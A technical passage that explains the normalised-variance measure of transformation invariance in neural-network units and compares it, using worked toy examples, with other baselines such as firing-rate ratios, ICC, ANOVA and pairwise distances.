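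Suppose instead that a unit's value is pure noise, drawn independently for each cell with variance σ². Every row and every column is then a list of independent draws, so TV and SV both have an expected value of σ² and their ratio is about 1. B behaves much like this. Its NV of 1.125 is slightly above 1, but with only nine cells the difference could easily be chance.

### Reading the values

Quiroga and colleagues call a unit clearly invariant if its NV is 0. The decomposition supports this. NV can be 0 only if TV is 0, which happens only when the transformation effect and the interaction are both 0. SV must also be positive, so the unit must respond to some difference between samples.

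They call a unit approximately invariant if its NV is below 1, which is too lenient for values close to 1. Take a unit with a sample effect of 1, an interaction of 9 and no transformation effect. Its NV is 9/10, so it would count as approximately invariant, even though most of its variation comes from responding to rotations differently for each sample. A unit of pure noise will also have an NV just below 1 about as often as just above it. The formula gives no threshold for when a unit is invariant enough, and the researchers say they lack a proper theory of approximate invariance.

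They also explain that an NV of 0.5 means that SV is twice TV, which follows from the definition. The sample effect need not be twice the transformation effect, though, because a unit with no transformation effect also has an NV of 0.5 if its interaction is as large as its sample effect.

For an NV of 1, they suggest that the dataset may already contain transformed samples, or that training may have made the two variances similar. As an example of the first case, suppose the samples are four pictures of an arrow, one each pointing up, right, down and left, and the transformations are rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A unit outputs 1 if the arrow points up and 0 otherwise. Every row and every column in the table of its outputs then contains a single 1 and three 0s, so TV and SV are both 0.25 and NV is 1. All of the variation comes from the interaction between picture and rotation,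 since every picture and every rotation has the same mean output.

This unit detects upward arrows without error, so it is neither noisy nor insensitive. A later layer could use it, for example by adding its output to those of three similar units that detect the other directions. An NV of 1 shows only that the unit isn't invariant to rotation on these samples, and can't distinguish it from B.

The value for such a unit also depends on the shape of the table. If we use 1,000 pictures, with 250 for each direction, TV is still 0.25, but SV falls to about 0.188 and NV rises to 1.33. The reason is that the two interaction terms in the exact formulas are no longer equal. Their ratio is m(n − 1) divided by n(m − 1), or roughly m/(m − 1) when there are many samples. With the 25 rotations that Quiroga and colleagues use, this is only 1.04 and hardly matters. With four rotations, a researcher shouldn't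 treat the difference between 1 and 1.33 as a sign that the transformation effect is larger than the sample effect. (Noise still averages about 1 in such a table, since chance differences between the row means add a small sample effect to SV.)

When the value is above 1, Quiroga and colleagues conclude that the unit is not approximately invariant. This conclusion is well supported when the value is far above 1, as with C's 16, because only a transformation effect much larger than the sample effect could produce a value that high.

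### Scale and nearly dead units

Multiplying all of a unit's activations by a constant c multiplies TV and SV by c², so the ratio stays the same. Adding a constant b to every activation changes neither variance. For any c other than zero,

$$\mathrm{NV}(c\,a + b) = \frac{c^2\,\mathrm{TV}(a)}{c^2\,\mathrm{SV}(a)} = \mathrm{NV}(a).$$

Multiplying C's values by 25 raises its TV to 1, the same as A's and B's, and its SV to 0.0625, so its NV remains 16. Researchers can therefore compare units in different layers even when one layer's activations are much larger, which is the reason Quiroga and colleagues gave for normalising TV.

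The same property helps with very large activations. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B has a variance of nearly 20,000 between texts, so the hypothetical TV of about 650 from the previous section would give it an NV of only about 0.03.

However, ignoring scale is a problem when a unit varies too little to have any practical effect. NV still compares the unit's tiny changes between samples with its even tinier changes under transformation. The main network in the 2023 paper uses ELU, a smoother relative of ReLU that outputs z when z is positive and eᶻ − 1 when it is negative. When z is far below zero, the output stays close to −1 but is never quite constant. Suppose z is −10 for one sample and −10.1 for its rotated copy, and −11 and −11.1 for another sample and its copy. All four outputs lie between −0.99999 and −0.99995. For most purposes the unit is constant, like D, yet its NV is 0.014,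 lower than A's.

This unit's SV is about 0.0000000004, which shows that its output barely varies across samples. Researchers should therefore report TV and SV alongside NV, and choose a minimum SV below which they don't interpret NV. Reporting both variances also shows whether a low NV, such as 0.05, comes from a small TV or a large SV, which someone comparing two networks will usually want to know.

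A floor on SV brings back some of the dependence on scale that the ratio removed. In a ReLU network, a unit with small activations can still matter if the weights leading out of it are large. To allow for this, a researcher can multiply SV by the sum of the squares of the outgoing weights and put the floor on the product. Multiplying a unit's activations by 25 and dividing its outgoing weights by 25, as in the previous section, multiplies SV by 625 and divides the sum of squares by 625, so the product doesn't change.

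No minimum SV can rule out every weak result. Suppose a unit outputs 100 for one sample in 1,000, under every transformation, and 0 for all the others. Its TV is 0 and its SV is about 10, so it has a perfect NV of 0 and passes any reasonable minimum. The unit may be a very selective detector, like the neurons that respond to one actress, or it may have reacted to an incidental feature of one photograph. All the evidence for its invariance comes from a single row of the table. Neither variance reveals this, but counting the samples that move the unit away from its usual output would.

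### When a variance is zero

The ratio needs a separate rule when the sample variance in its denominator is exactly zero. In 2019, Quiroga and colleagues described their formula as valid when both variances are zero, but didn't say what value 0/0 should take. They set the ratio to infinity in a second case, but the printed condition requires the sample variance to be both zero and greater than zero. They presumably meant that the sample variance is zero while the transformation variance is not. They expected such cases to be very rare with enough samples and transformations.

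The rule for two zeros appeared a year later. Quiroga (2020), in *Medidas de Invarianza y Equivarianza a Transformaciones en Redes Neuronales Convolucionales*, a summary of his doctoral thesis, set NV to 1 when both variances are zero and kept infinity for the case where only SV is zero. The 2023 paper has the same two rules:

| TV | SV | NV in 2019 | NV in 2020 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no value given | 1 |
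| above 0 | 0 | infinity (apparently) | infinity |
| 0 | above 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the newer rules, D has an NV of 1, which Quiroga and colleagues call a compromise. A score of 0 would rank D ahead of every useful unit in the network. With a score of 1, D no longer appears invariant, but it now has almost the same score as B and exactly the same score as the arrow detector with four pictures, although the three units do entirely different things.

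The rule also affects averages. Suppose 70% of the units in a layer are dead, as in the OPT language model of the previous section, and every other unit has an NV of 0.1. If dead units score 1, the layer's average is 0.73, which suggests little invariance even though every working unit is strongly invariant. Scoring them 0 would be worse, because the average would fall to 0.03 and the dead units would look perfectly invariant. Leaving them out gives 0.1. The clearest solution is to treat the NV of a dead unit as missing and report the share of dead units separately.

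NV is infinite when transforming the input changes the unit's value but switching between samples doesn't. Quiroga and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of centred objects on a black background. A unit at the edge of a feature map receives only black pixels from every original image, so its value is constant. Shifting or enlarging the images can bring other pixels into its receptive field, which changes its value. They regard this as a sign that the transformed images no longer resemble the original data.

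The example explains a very high NV better than an infinite one, because SV is an average over all the columns, including those for shifted images. Suppose a border unit outputs 0 for each of three original digits, and 2, 5 and 3 once a shift has moved the digits to the edge. The second column varies between samples, so SV is 1.17. TV is 6.33, and NV is 5.4. For SV to be exactly 0, the unit's response must depend only on the transformation, so that all samples in a column give the same value. This could happen if the software filled the space left by a shift with the same grey in every image and the unit saw only that grey strip.

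Rounding can determine whether either rule applies. The number format that neural networks commonly use keeps only about seven significant digits, so two activations that should be equal may differ in the last digit. TV and SV are then both tiny instead of zero, and NV is a ratio of rounding errors. A floor on SV handles this case too.

### Alternatives to a ratio

Quiroga and colleagues first considered subtracting SV from TV and passing the difference, d, through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal variances would give 0.5, and lower scores would mean more invariance. They chose division instead because a difference still depends on the scale of the activations.

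Unit C is an example of this problem. Its TV is sixteen times its SV, but the difference is only 0.0015, so its score would be 0.5004, almost perfect balance. Unit D, with a difference of 0, would score 0.5. Multiplying C's activations by 100 would raise its difference to 15 and its score to more than 0.999999.

They also considered using the logistic function to squash NV into a fixed range, with 0.5 for equal variances, but decided against it to avoid suggesting a theory of approximate invariance that doesn't yet exist. The ratio TV/(TV + SV) gives such a range without the logistic function, and is 0.055 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.94 for C. It puts the units in the same order as NV and stays finite when only SV is zero, but it contains no new information.

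Another candidate was the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Quiroga and colleagues thought it could work, but pointed out that many networks are designed to keep the mean activation at zero, so the measure would divide by a number close to zero. A more important weakness here is that dividing by the mean corrects for scale but doesn't measure whether the unit responds to anything. The score that Cooper and colleagues used for objects in new orientations has the same problem. Along its first row, D has a standard deviation of 0 and a mean of 7, so its coefficient of variation is 0, the best possible score. The coefficient also changes when we add a constant to the activations. Adding 90 to every value in A's first row cuts its coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01, though the unit still responds to the input in the same way.

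Quiroga and colleagues allow standard deviations in place of variances for numerical stability, and say that this doesn't affect the interpretation. It does change the values. If we take the square roots of TV and SV after averaging, their ratio is the square root of NV, so A moves from 0.058 to 0.24 and C from 16 to 4. The order of the units and the meaning of 1 stay the same. If we instead divide the average standard deviation of the rows by that of the columns, the result is no longer a simple function of NV. For the face detector, this gives 0.30, while the square root of its NV is 0.38. Published values are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same version.

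### Feature maps

A feature map has one TV and one SV for each position in its grid. Quiroga and colleagues average TV over all positions, average SV over all positions, and only then divide:

$$\mathrm{NV}(F) = \frac{\sum_{p}\mathrm{TV}(F_p)}{\sum_{p}\mathrm{SV}(F_p)},$$

where p runs over the positions. The number of positions cancels, so it makes no difference to NV that the 2019 paper added the variances up and the 2023 paper averages them.

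Alternatively, one can compute NV at each position and then average the ratios, but Quiroga and colleagues warn that these ratios can vary wildly. For example, suppose three positions near the centre of a map each have a TV of 1 and an SV of 10, and a fourth, at the border, has a TV of 0.0004 and an SV of 0.00001. The ratios are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 40, and their average is about 10. The map appears highly sensitive to the transformation because of one position where both variances are tiny. Averaging TV and SV separately before dividing gives 0.1. If the border position had an SV of exactly zero, the average of the ratios would be infinite, while dividing last would still give 0.1.

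Dividing last gives a weighted average of the ratios, with each position's SV as its weight. Positions that hardly respond to the samples get little weight, so the method has something like a built-in floor on SV.

Quiroga and colleagues don't extend this protection to whole layers. To plot a network layer by layer, they average the NV values of all the units or feature maps in each layer. A few feature maps with a very low SV can therefore raise a layer's average, just as the border position did inside the map. A median would be less vulnerable, and so would summing TV and SV over the layer before dividing. However, units with large activations would dominate those sums, so the result would depend on how scale is distributed across the layer's units.

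Averaging variances over positions is also different from averaging activations over positions. For example, a map might have two cells that hold 4 and 0 for an image, and 0 and 4 after the image shifts. Each cell changes by 4, so each has a row variance of 8, and the map's TV is 8. The mean activation of the map is 2 both times. Averaging the activations first would therefore show perfect invariance to the shift, while averaging the variances, as Quiroga and colleagues do, would show a large variance. Both results are correct, because the mean is invariant even though the individual cells aren't. Many networks average each feature map just before the final layer, and for those the invariance of the mean may be more relevant.

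### Running the computation

Quiroga and colleagues compute their running means and variances with Welford's method. For each list, the program stores the number of values so far, k, their mean, v̄, and the sum of their squared differences from that mean, M. When the next value v arrives, k goes up by 1 and

$$\bar{v}_{k} = \bar{v}_{k-1} + \frac{v - \bar{v}_{k-1}}{k}, \qquad M_{k} = M_{k-1} + (v - \bar{v}_{k-1})(v - \bar{v}_{k}).$$

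At the end, the variance is M/(k − 1). For A's first row, the program starts with a mean of 10 and an M of 0. After the 9, the mean is 9.5 and M is 0.5. After the 11, the mean is 10 again and M is 2, so the variance is 2/2 = 1, as before. The program never rereads an earlier value. The method also avoids a common numerical error that comes from subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squares. When the activations are large and nearly constant, those two numbers are almost identical, so the result can lose most of its accuracy.

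The full procedure passes through the table twice:

1. For TV, take each sample in turn and run the network on all its transformed versions. When the row is complete, add its variance to a running average and start afresh with the next sample.
2. For SV, take each transformation in turn and run the network on all the samples. When the column is complete, add its variance to a second running average.
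3. Divide the first average by the second for each unit, after averaging over positions if the unit belongs to a feature map.

The time grows in proportion to k × n × m, where k is the number of units, n the number of samples and m the number of transformations. With 1,000 samples and 25 rotations, each pass runs the network 25,000 times, so the two passes run it 50,000 times in total.

Memory use depends on the number of units and on how many inputs the network processes at once (the batch size), but not on the size of the response table. Quiroga and colleagues estimate that a network with one million activations needs up to 32 megabytes for a batch of 8 inputs and about 2 gigabytes for a batch of 512. Ten million activations with a batch of 512 would need about 20 gigabytes, which is too much for many graphics cards. A smaller batch reduces the memory needed without changing the result.

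A single pass would also be enough if the program kept a separate running mean and M for every column while working through the rows. For the small network of 25,098 units described earlier, with 25 rotations, this means storing about 1.25 million numbers, or 5 megabytes, and it halves the number of runs. For a network with ten million units, it would need about 2 gigabytes, and a second pass might be better.

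The table doesn't need to be very large. Quiroga and colleagues computed NV with 2,304 samples and 2,304 transformations, about 5.3 million cells for each unit, and compared smaller tables against the result. The error was at most 10.6% with only 24 of each and at most 1.5% with 385 of each, and they considered the latter size a reasonable compromise. A 10% error wouldn't affect the distinction between A and B, but it could move a unit's NV across 1.

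Quiroga and his colleagues have released their code as tmeasures (*Transformational Measures*), an open-source library for networks written in the PyTorch framework. It computes invariance measures and draws them as heatmaps, with one column per layer and one block per unit or feature map. It provides two views of the same data, one ordered by sample and the other by transformation, which correspond to the two passes above. Its examples measure how a small network for handwritten digits responds to rotation and how ResNet18, an image classifier, responds to changes in brightness. The rule for two zeros changed after the 2019 paper, so it helps to check what score the installed version gives a unit with a constant output, such as D.

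## What other baselines have been used, and which insensitive units do they catch?

NV compares a unit's changes under transformation with its changes between samples. Researchers have used several other comparisons, some older than NV, which differ in how they score insensitive units. Some give a constant unit a poor score, some leave its score undefined, and one gives it a perfect score. Units A to D illustrate these differences. A distinguishes the samples, B takes the values 4, 5 and 6 for every sample, C changes with the transformation, and D always outputs 7.

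### The firing-rate ratio

Goodfellow and colleagues treated a unit as a detector that either fires or stays quiet. It fires when its activation is above a threshold, which they set separately for each unit so that it fired on 1% of random inputs. They called this share the global firing rate, G. Next, they found the inputs that activated the unit most strongly, transformed each of them slightly in several ways, and counted how often the unit still fired. This second share is the local firing rate, L, and the unit's score is

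$$S = \frac{L}{G}.$$

A unit that keeps firing under every transformation has an L of 1, so with G at 0.01 the highest possible score is 100. If L were not divided by G, a unit that fired at everything would also look perfectly robust. G is therefore the baseline, as SV is in NV.

Some units signal a feature with a low activation instead of a high one, so Goodfellow and colleagues flipped the sign of a unit's activations if that gave a higher score. They didn't do this in networks trained to keep their units mostly inactive, where a high activation is the natural signal.

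Nine cells are too few for a 1% threshold, so each of the four units has a threshold that selects the top third of its cells. A's threshold then lies between 6 and 9, so A fires only on the three versions of the first sample. Its L is 1, its G is 1/3, and its score is 3, the maximum here. B fires on its three 6s, which are in three different rows. C fires only under the third transformation. B and C both have an L of 1/3 and a score of 1, which is the minimum because a unit always fires on its strongest input.

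D needs a special rule because no threshold makes it fire on a third of the inputs, or on 1% of them. For units that often repeat the same value, Goodfellow and colleagues chose "the smallest value" of the threshold that gives a G above 0.01. (They presumably meant the largest, because lowering a threshold never makes a unit fire less.) Any threshold below 7 makes D fire on every input, so L, G and the score are all 1. A dead unit also scores 1, with a threshold just below zero, so the ratio catches both kinds of constant unit.

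This also makes it safe to average over only the best units in a layer, which Goodfellow and colleagues did because different units may be invariant to different things. Dead units score 1, so they rank at the bottom, whereas TV would rank them at the top. The average then doesn't show how many units are dead.

The rule can fail to separate very selective ReLU units from dead ones. The unit that outputs 100 for one sample in 1,000, under every transformation, and 0 for the rest has a G of only 0.001 at any threshold between 0 and 100. That is too low, so the rule moves the threshold below zero. The unit then counts as firing on every input and scores 1, the same as a dead unit, although its NV is 0. Goodfellow and colleagues were working with units that seldom produced exact ties. In a modern ReLU network, where many units are at zero for almost every input, the rule could reject the most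 selective detectors along with the dead units.

Because the threshold is a percentile, the score depends only on the order of a unit's activations, so rescaling them or adding a constant doesn't change the score. But the score also ignores variation below the threshold. If A's second row changed from 2, 1, 3 to 8, 0, 2, A would still score 3, while its NV would rise from 0.058 to 0.39.

Quiroga and colleagues object that nothing justifies the choice of 1%, and that the idea of firing, borrowed from biology, has limited value for modern networks. They also point out that finding a percentile exactly requires storing every activation for every sample, which takes about a gigabyte for 25,098 units and 10,000 images. A running variance needs only a few numbers per unit.

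### What the 2009 tests found

Goodfellow and colleagues tested their measure with two kinds of input. The first was gratings, which are striped patterns whose brightness varies as a sine wave. They found the grating that a unit responded to most strongly, then shifted or rotated its stripes without changing anything else. The second was natural video, which includes changes that are hard to produce with a formula, such as an object turning in depth. For video, the "transformed versions" of an image patch were the same patch in the five frames before and the five frames after, which span a sixth of a second in total at sixty frames per second.

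Shifting gratings and videos of sideways movement gave similar scores on 378 small autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input. The two tests agreed less for rotation, perhaps because the camera was rotated by hand, which adds other movements.

Adding layers raised the autoencoders' score only slightly, though the increase was statistically significant across 100 copies of the best network trained at each depth from one to three layers. Deeper networks lost some invariance to sideways movement and gained some to rotation. Tuning the training of a single layer had a larger effect, raising the score from 25.88 for a network with no constraints on its weights or activity to 32.41 for the best one.

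The increases were larger in a two-layer convolutional deep belief network, an early design that pools the responses of neighbouring units and so has some tolerance to small shifts built in:

| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted gratings | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Rotated gratings | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video, sideways movement | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video, rotation in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

Rotation in depth was the most complex change Goodfellow and colleagues tested, and its score rose by the largest proportion, about 80%, from the first layer to the second. This doesn't necessarily mean that the second layer had learned more about rotation, because its pooling units covered patches 31 pixels wide, compared with 11 in the first layer, so the same movement displaced a smaller part of each patch. They gave the difference in patch size as a reason not to compare this network with the autoencoders,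 and it also complicates the comparison between the network's own layers.

The video scores also have a baseline above 1. If the strongest frame counts as one of the eleven, as the printed definition implies, a unit of pure noise fires on that frame and has about a 1% chance of firing on each of the other ten. Its L is then 0.1 and its score is 10, whereas a constant unit would score 1. On that reading, the first layer's 10.7 for rotation in depth is hardly better than noise, and the second layer's 19.3 is the first real sign of invariance.

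The researchers also tested selectivity more directly by scoring units on how much information they carried about object categories in a standard set of photographs. None of their networks scored well. The units were robust detectors of something other than those categories.

In *Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kanazawa, Sharma and Jacobs (2014) reused the ratio to test a network that applies each filter to an image at six sizes and keeps the strongest response. They resized handwritten digits to between 0.3 and 1.2 times their original size and averaged the scores of the top 20% of units. The network scored higher than an ordinary convolutional network and had a lower error rate on digits of varying size (3.13% versus 3.48%). Because the invariance was built in, the result tests the measure as much as the network.

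### A threshold on activity

Cooper and colleagues published a score in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 that has no baseline of this kind. The score is 1 when a neuron's average activations for one object are equal over two sets of orientations. They added a condition on activity to deal with neurons whose invariance is trivial.

First, they divide each neuron's activations by its own maximum, which leaves out neurons whose maximum is 0. They then take the 95th percentile of activity over all neurons and images as a threshold, τ. A neuron's score for an object counts only if both averages reach τ. They reason that a neuron with two low averages isn't responding to anything, and that any activity it shows is probably noise.

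If the first transformation forms one set and the other two form the second, the scores without the threshold, averaged over the three samples, are 1 for A, 0.95 for B, 0.38 for C and 1 for D. The score detects C's dependence on the transformation but barely separates A from B. One reason is that averaging over a set hides variation within it. B's first row is 5, 4, 6, and the average of 4 and 6 is 5, so B appears not to have changed.

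Suppose the other neurons in the layer put τ at 0.8. A passes for the first sample, where both averages are 10/11, or 0.91. B passes for the first two samples, with averages of 5/6. C never passes. D passes for every sample, because a constant divided by itself is 1. The three surviving units all score 1. The threshold removes the quiet unit, C, and would remove a dead one, but it can't remove a unit that is always on, like D.

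Always-on units could even drive the others out. If they make up more than 5% of the neurons, then more than 5% of all the normalised activities equal 1, the maximum, so τ is 1 as well. Only a neuron at its maximum for every image in both sets can then pass, which in practice means the constant ones. (This assumes that τ comes from the normalised activities, as the description suggests.)

None of this undermines Cooper and colleagues' main finding, that neurons were more invariant across orientations to which the network generalised well than across those where it failed. A constant neuron would score 1 on both groups of orientations, which would raise both averages and shrink the difference between them.

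### A separate score for selectivity

Cooper and colleagues based their score on earlier work that measured selectivity too. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, arranged each neuron's average activations in a grid, with a row for each category, such as a car model, and a column for each viewpoint. They call the row with the highest average the neuron's preferred category. If â is the average of that row and ā is the average of all the other rows, the selectivity score is

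$$\frac{\hat{a} - \bar{a}}{\hat{a} + \bar{a}}.$$

The selectivity score is 0 when the neuron responds equally to all categories and 1 when it responds to only one. The invariance score is 1 minus the difference between the highest and lowest values in the preferred row. The combined score is the square root of their product, so a neuron does well only if both are high.

Both scores are computed after rescaling each unit's whole grid to run from 0 to 1. A's lowest activation is 1 and its highest is 11, so its preferred row of 10, 9 and 11 becomes 0.9, 0.8 and 1. That gives A a selectivity of 0.57, an invariance of 0.8 and a combined score of 0.67. B's selectivity is 0 because its three rows have the same average. Its invariance is also 0, because rescaling stretches its values of 4, 5 and 6 to 0, 0.5 and 1.

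C is more useful for identifying viewpoint than category. Madan and colleagues also compute the scores with rows and columns exchanged, which measures selectivity for viewpoint and invariance to category. C has a selectivity of only 0.14 for category but 0.5 for viewpoint, so it counts as a viewpoint neuron, with a combined score of 0.63. This label is fair because C's activation depends on which transformation the network's input has undergone and hardly at all on the sample. NV shows only that C isn't invariant.

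The published method gives D no score. To rescale D's constant grid, it subtracts the minimum, which leaves only zeros, and then divides them by their maximum, which is also zero. Testing for a constant grid before rescaling would solve this. Such units could then be given a selectivity of 0, however perfect their invariance, because all their rows have the same average and so â − ā is 0.

Madan and colleagues trained networks to name both the category and the viewpoint of an object, but kept some combinations out of the training data, so a network might see one car model only from the front and another only from the side. As the training data covered more combinations, the combined scores rose and the networks became more accurate on unseen combinations. Networks with separate layers for each task did better on both measures than networks that shared layers. These are correlations, but they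 link a score that requires selectivity to performance on new inputs, which a measure of stability alone could not do convincingly.

### Comparing whole layers

In *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) adapt the firing-rate ratio to a whole layer of units. They measure the similarity of two images as the dot product of the layer's activations for each. The invariance score is the local similarity (the average over pairs that differ only by a transformation) divided by the global similarity (the average over all pairs).

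One study scored VGG-16, an image classifier, on a collection of sports videos. It treated frames at most five apart in the same video as transformed versions of each other. From the earliest layer tested to the last one before the classifier, the scores were 2.30, 2.31, 2.43, 2.87 and 4.00, with most of the increase in the last two steps.

The ratio for a layer with just one unit shows how it treats insensitive units. If each image also forms a pair with itself, the local similarity for a sample is the square of the unit's mean in that row, and the global similarity is the square of its mean μ over the whole table. The ratio is then

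$$1 + \frac{\text{variance of the row means}}{\mu^2},$$

where the variance has divisor n. This gives 1.34 for A, 1.00 for B, 1.02 for C and 1.00 for D, so only A stands out.

A dead unit adds nothing to any similarity, so it doesn't affect the layer's score. An always-on unit adds the same amount to the local and the global similarity, which pulls the ratio towards 1. For a layer of all four units, the ratio is 1.10. A very large constant activation would bring the ratio almost exactly to 1, whatever the other units had learned. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557, so it would add about 6.5 million to the similarity of any two texts, while an ordinary activation of 0.2 would add 0.04.

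The formula doesn't include TV. Replacing A's first row with 30, 0, 0 leaves its mean at 10 and the ratio at 1.34, though the unit now responds under only one transformation. Leaving out the pairs of an image with itself would reveal the change in this small table, since every remaining product in that row is 0. With many transformations it would make little difference, because stronger responses can make up for less frequent ones. A high ratio is therefore good evidence that a layer distinguishes between samples, but weaker evidence that it is invariant to the transformation.

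Objects that don't move can also raise a score for invariance to motion, as Eberle and colleagues found when they traced the last layer's similarities back to pairs of pixels. In a video of a diver, the similarity came from parts of her rotating body, as it should. But in a video of a corner kick, much of it came from the stationary corner flag, and in a golf video it came partly from a small red object in the grass. The researchers compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

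### Correlation between original and transformed activations

Another approach is to correlate a unit's activations for the original samples with its activations for the transformed ones, which means correlating the first column of the response table with each of the others. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the paired activations lie on a rising straight line and about 0 when the two columns are unrelated.

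A's first column (10, 2, 5) has a correlation of 0.96 with its second (9, 1, 6) and also with its third. B's first column has correlations of 0 and −0.5 with its other two. Correlation therefore separates A from B, because, like NV, it requires differences between samples that survive the transformation.

Correlation fails on C, whose columns are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, then 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, then 0.09, 0.10, 0.11. Each column is the first plus a constant, so the correlations are exactly 1. Correlation subtracts each column's mean, which discards the uniform shift that makes up most of C's variation. It also ignores changes of scale, so a unit whose activations all doubled under rotation would get a perfect score too. Neither case meets the definition of invariance, which requires equal activations. Ignoring these changes is still acceptable for some purposes, since the order of the samples is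 intact and a later layer might be able to undo the shift.

The correlation is undefined for D because the formula divides by the standard deviation of each column, and D's are zero. The same happens with a dead unit. This failure is safe if the software reports a missing value, but a program that replaces missing values with 0 or 1 before averaging can hide it.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, deals with C. Statisticians use it to judge how well several raters agree when they all rate the same subjects. With samples as subjects and transformations as raters, the simplest version is

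$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{m\,\mathrm{Var}(r) - \mathrm{TV}}{m\,\mathrm{Var}(r) + (m-1)\,\mathrm{TV}},$$

where r lists the row means and m is the number of transformations. A's row means are 10, 2 and 5, with a variance of 16.33, so its ICC is (49 − 1)/(49 + 2), or 0.94. The result is −0.5 for B and −0.37 for C. A rater who always gives ten points more than the others disagrees with them in this version, while the ordinary correlation would find perfect agreement. D is still undefined.

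Another version of the ICC, which measures consistency, removes the raters' average differences first and gives C a perfect 1 again. Anyone who reports an ICC for a unit should therefore say which version they used.

The simple ICC equals 1 − NV if the table has many samples and the transformation has no average effect. For A, which nearly meets the second condition, the ICC is 0.941 and 1 − NV is 0.942 even with three samples. The two diverge when the transformation shifts all the activations together. With many samples, the ICC is 1 minus the ratio of TV to the pooled variance of all the cells, and a shift raises that variance. The ICC can't fall below −1/(m − 1), so C has an ICC of −0.37 but an NV of 16. The ICC is good enough for showing that a unit isn't invariant, but NV gives a better idea of how strongly the transformation dominates.

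### One-way analysis of variance

Quiroga and colleagues define a yes-or-no measure of invariance based on one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), with each column of the response table as one group. The null hypothesis is that all the columns have the same mean, and the unit counts as invariant unless the test rejects that hypothesis.

The test statistic compares the spread of the column means with the spread inside the columns. For a response table with n samples it is

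$$F = \frac{n\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{column means})}{\mathrm{SV}}.$$

ANOVA uses the same baseline as NV but a different numerator, which contains only the average effect of each transformation, multiplied by the number of samples.

F is 0.02 for A, 0.38 for B and 48 for C. With three samples and three transformations, the test rejects the null hypothesis at the usual 5% level if F is above 5.14, so it rejects the hypothesis for C but not for A or B. For D, F is 0/0, which is undefined, so a program that marks a unit as variant only when the test rejects would label D invariant by default.

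B's acceptance isn't just a result of having so few samples. Consider a unit with two samples and two transformations:

| Sample | First transformation | Second transformation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 |

The activation changes completely in every row, but both columns have a mean of 0.5, so F is 0, its lowest possible value, and the unit passes as invariant. More data with the same pattern would not change this. The detector of upward arrows also passes, since a quarter of the arrows point up after any of the four rotations. ANOVA misses these units because the transformation's effect on them depends on the sample, and this interaction cancels out in the column means. NV includes the interaction in TV, and its value for the unit in the table is 1.

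Large samples cause the opposite problem. Suppose a unit has a sample effect with a variance of 1, a transformation effect with a variance of 0.001 and no interaction. Its NV is 0.001, which is excellent. But with 10,000 samples its F is 10, and the test firmly rejects it. The test is designed to detect any difference in means, however small. This probably explains why it rejected nearly every unit when Quiroga and colleagues tried it.

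They correct for the number of tests with the Bonferroni method, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of units. This makes rejections rarer, but a large enough dataset will still produce them. They concede that invariance is a strange null hypothesis, since nobody assumes that a network has it, but defend the choice by arguing that researchers often test networks they have trained to be invariant. However, failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't confirm it, and a researcher could make more units pass by using fewer samples.

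One-way ANOVA also assumes that the groups are independent, but the columns of a response table contain the same samples. Repeated-measures ANOVA corrects for this by removing the sample effect from the denominator. It would test the column means better, but it would be less useful here because it would no longer compare the effect of the transformation with differences between samples.

### Pairwise distances

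Quiroga and colleagues also propose replacing variances with distances. For each row of the table, they average the distances between all pairs of activations, then average the results over the rows. They do the same for the columns and divide the row average by the column average to get what they call the normalised distance.

If the distance is the squared difference, nothing much changes. The average is again twice the variance, as it was for the training objective, except that the variance now has divisor n because each value also forms a pair with itself. The factor of 2 cancels in the ratio, so normalised distance differs from NV only in its divisors:

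$$\text{normalised distance} = \mathrm{NV} \times \frac{n(m-1)}{m(n-1)}.$$

The normalised distance equals the NV when there are as many samples as transformations. Otherwise, the change of divisor has a small advantage. The arrow detector's normalised distance is 1 with either four pictures or 1,000, while its NV rises from 1 to 1.33 only because the shape of the table changes. The drawback is that with four rotations and many samples, a unit of pure noise has an average normalised distance of about 0.75, where its NV would average about 1.

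Quiroga and colleagues suggest distances because they think variance assumes that activations cluster around a single value, while some units respond only to certain classes and so have two or more clusters. Variance is equivalent to an average of squared distances over pairs and makes no assumption about clusters, which weakens this argument. Other distances do behave differently from variance. The absolute difference gives less weight to extreme activations, which helps if a few unusual samples dominate SV. With absolute differences, the normalised distance is 0.25 for A, 1.2 for B and 4 for C, but still 0/0 for D.

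Using a distance helps more with feature maps, because it can compare two whole maps instead of one cell at a time. Quiroga and colleagues suggest using any measure of image similarity that suits the task. For example, a distance that ignores small displacements would be small when a map's pattern moves by one cell, even though the cell-by-cell variance might be large. The result then depends on the chosen distance, and a distance that ignores too much will make any map look invariant.

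Distances also take longer to compute, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of values. Quiroga and colleagues therefore compare only inputs that the network processes in the same batch, which makes the result approximate. For squared differences, this approximation is unnecessary because the variance gives the exact answer in a single pass.

### Units that are almost constant

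D is an extreme case because its output never varies. Suppose instead that a unit outputs 7.00, 7.01 and 7.02 for three samples, and that no transformation changes these values. Its NV is 0, its correlations and ICC are 1, its F is 0 and its firing-rate ratio is 3, the maximum. Madan and colleagues' rescaling stretches the three values to 0, 0.5 and 1, so the unit gets an invariance of 1 and a selectivity of 0.6, slightly higher than A's.

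The similarity ratio catches this unit, with a value of 1.000001, because it compares the differences between samples with the unit's mean. The selectivity score would also catch it without the rescaling, with a value of 0.001. But comparing with the mean has a drawback, because adding 90 to all of A's activations would reduce A's similarity ratio from 1.34 to 1.001.

The table below gives the results for the four units and for a silent unit, whose activations are all zero. The firing-rate ratio uses the one-in-three threshold, and Cooper and colleagues' score uses τ = 0.8.

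| Measure | Best value | A | B | C | D (always on) | Silent unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
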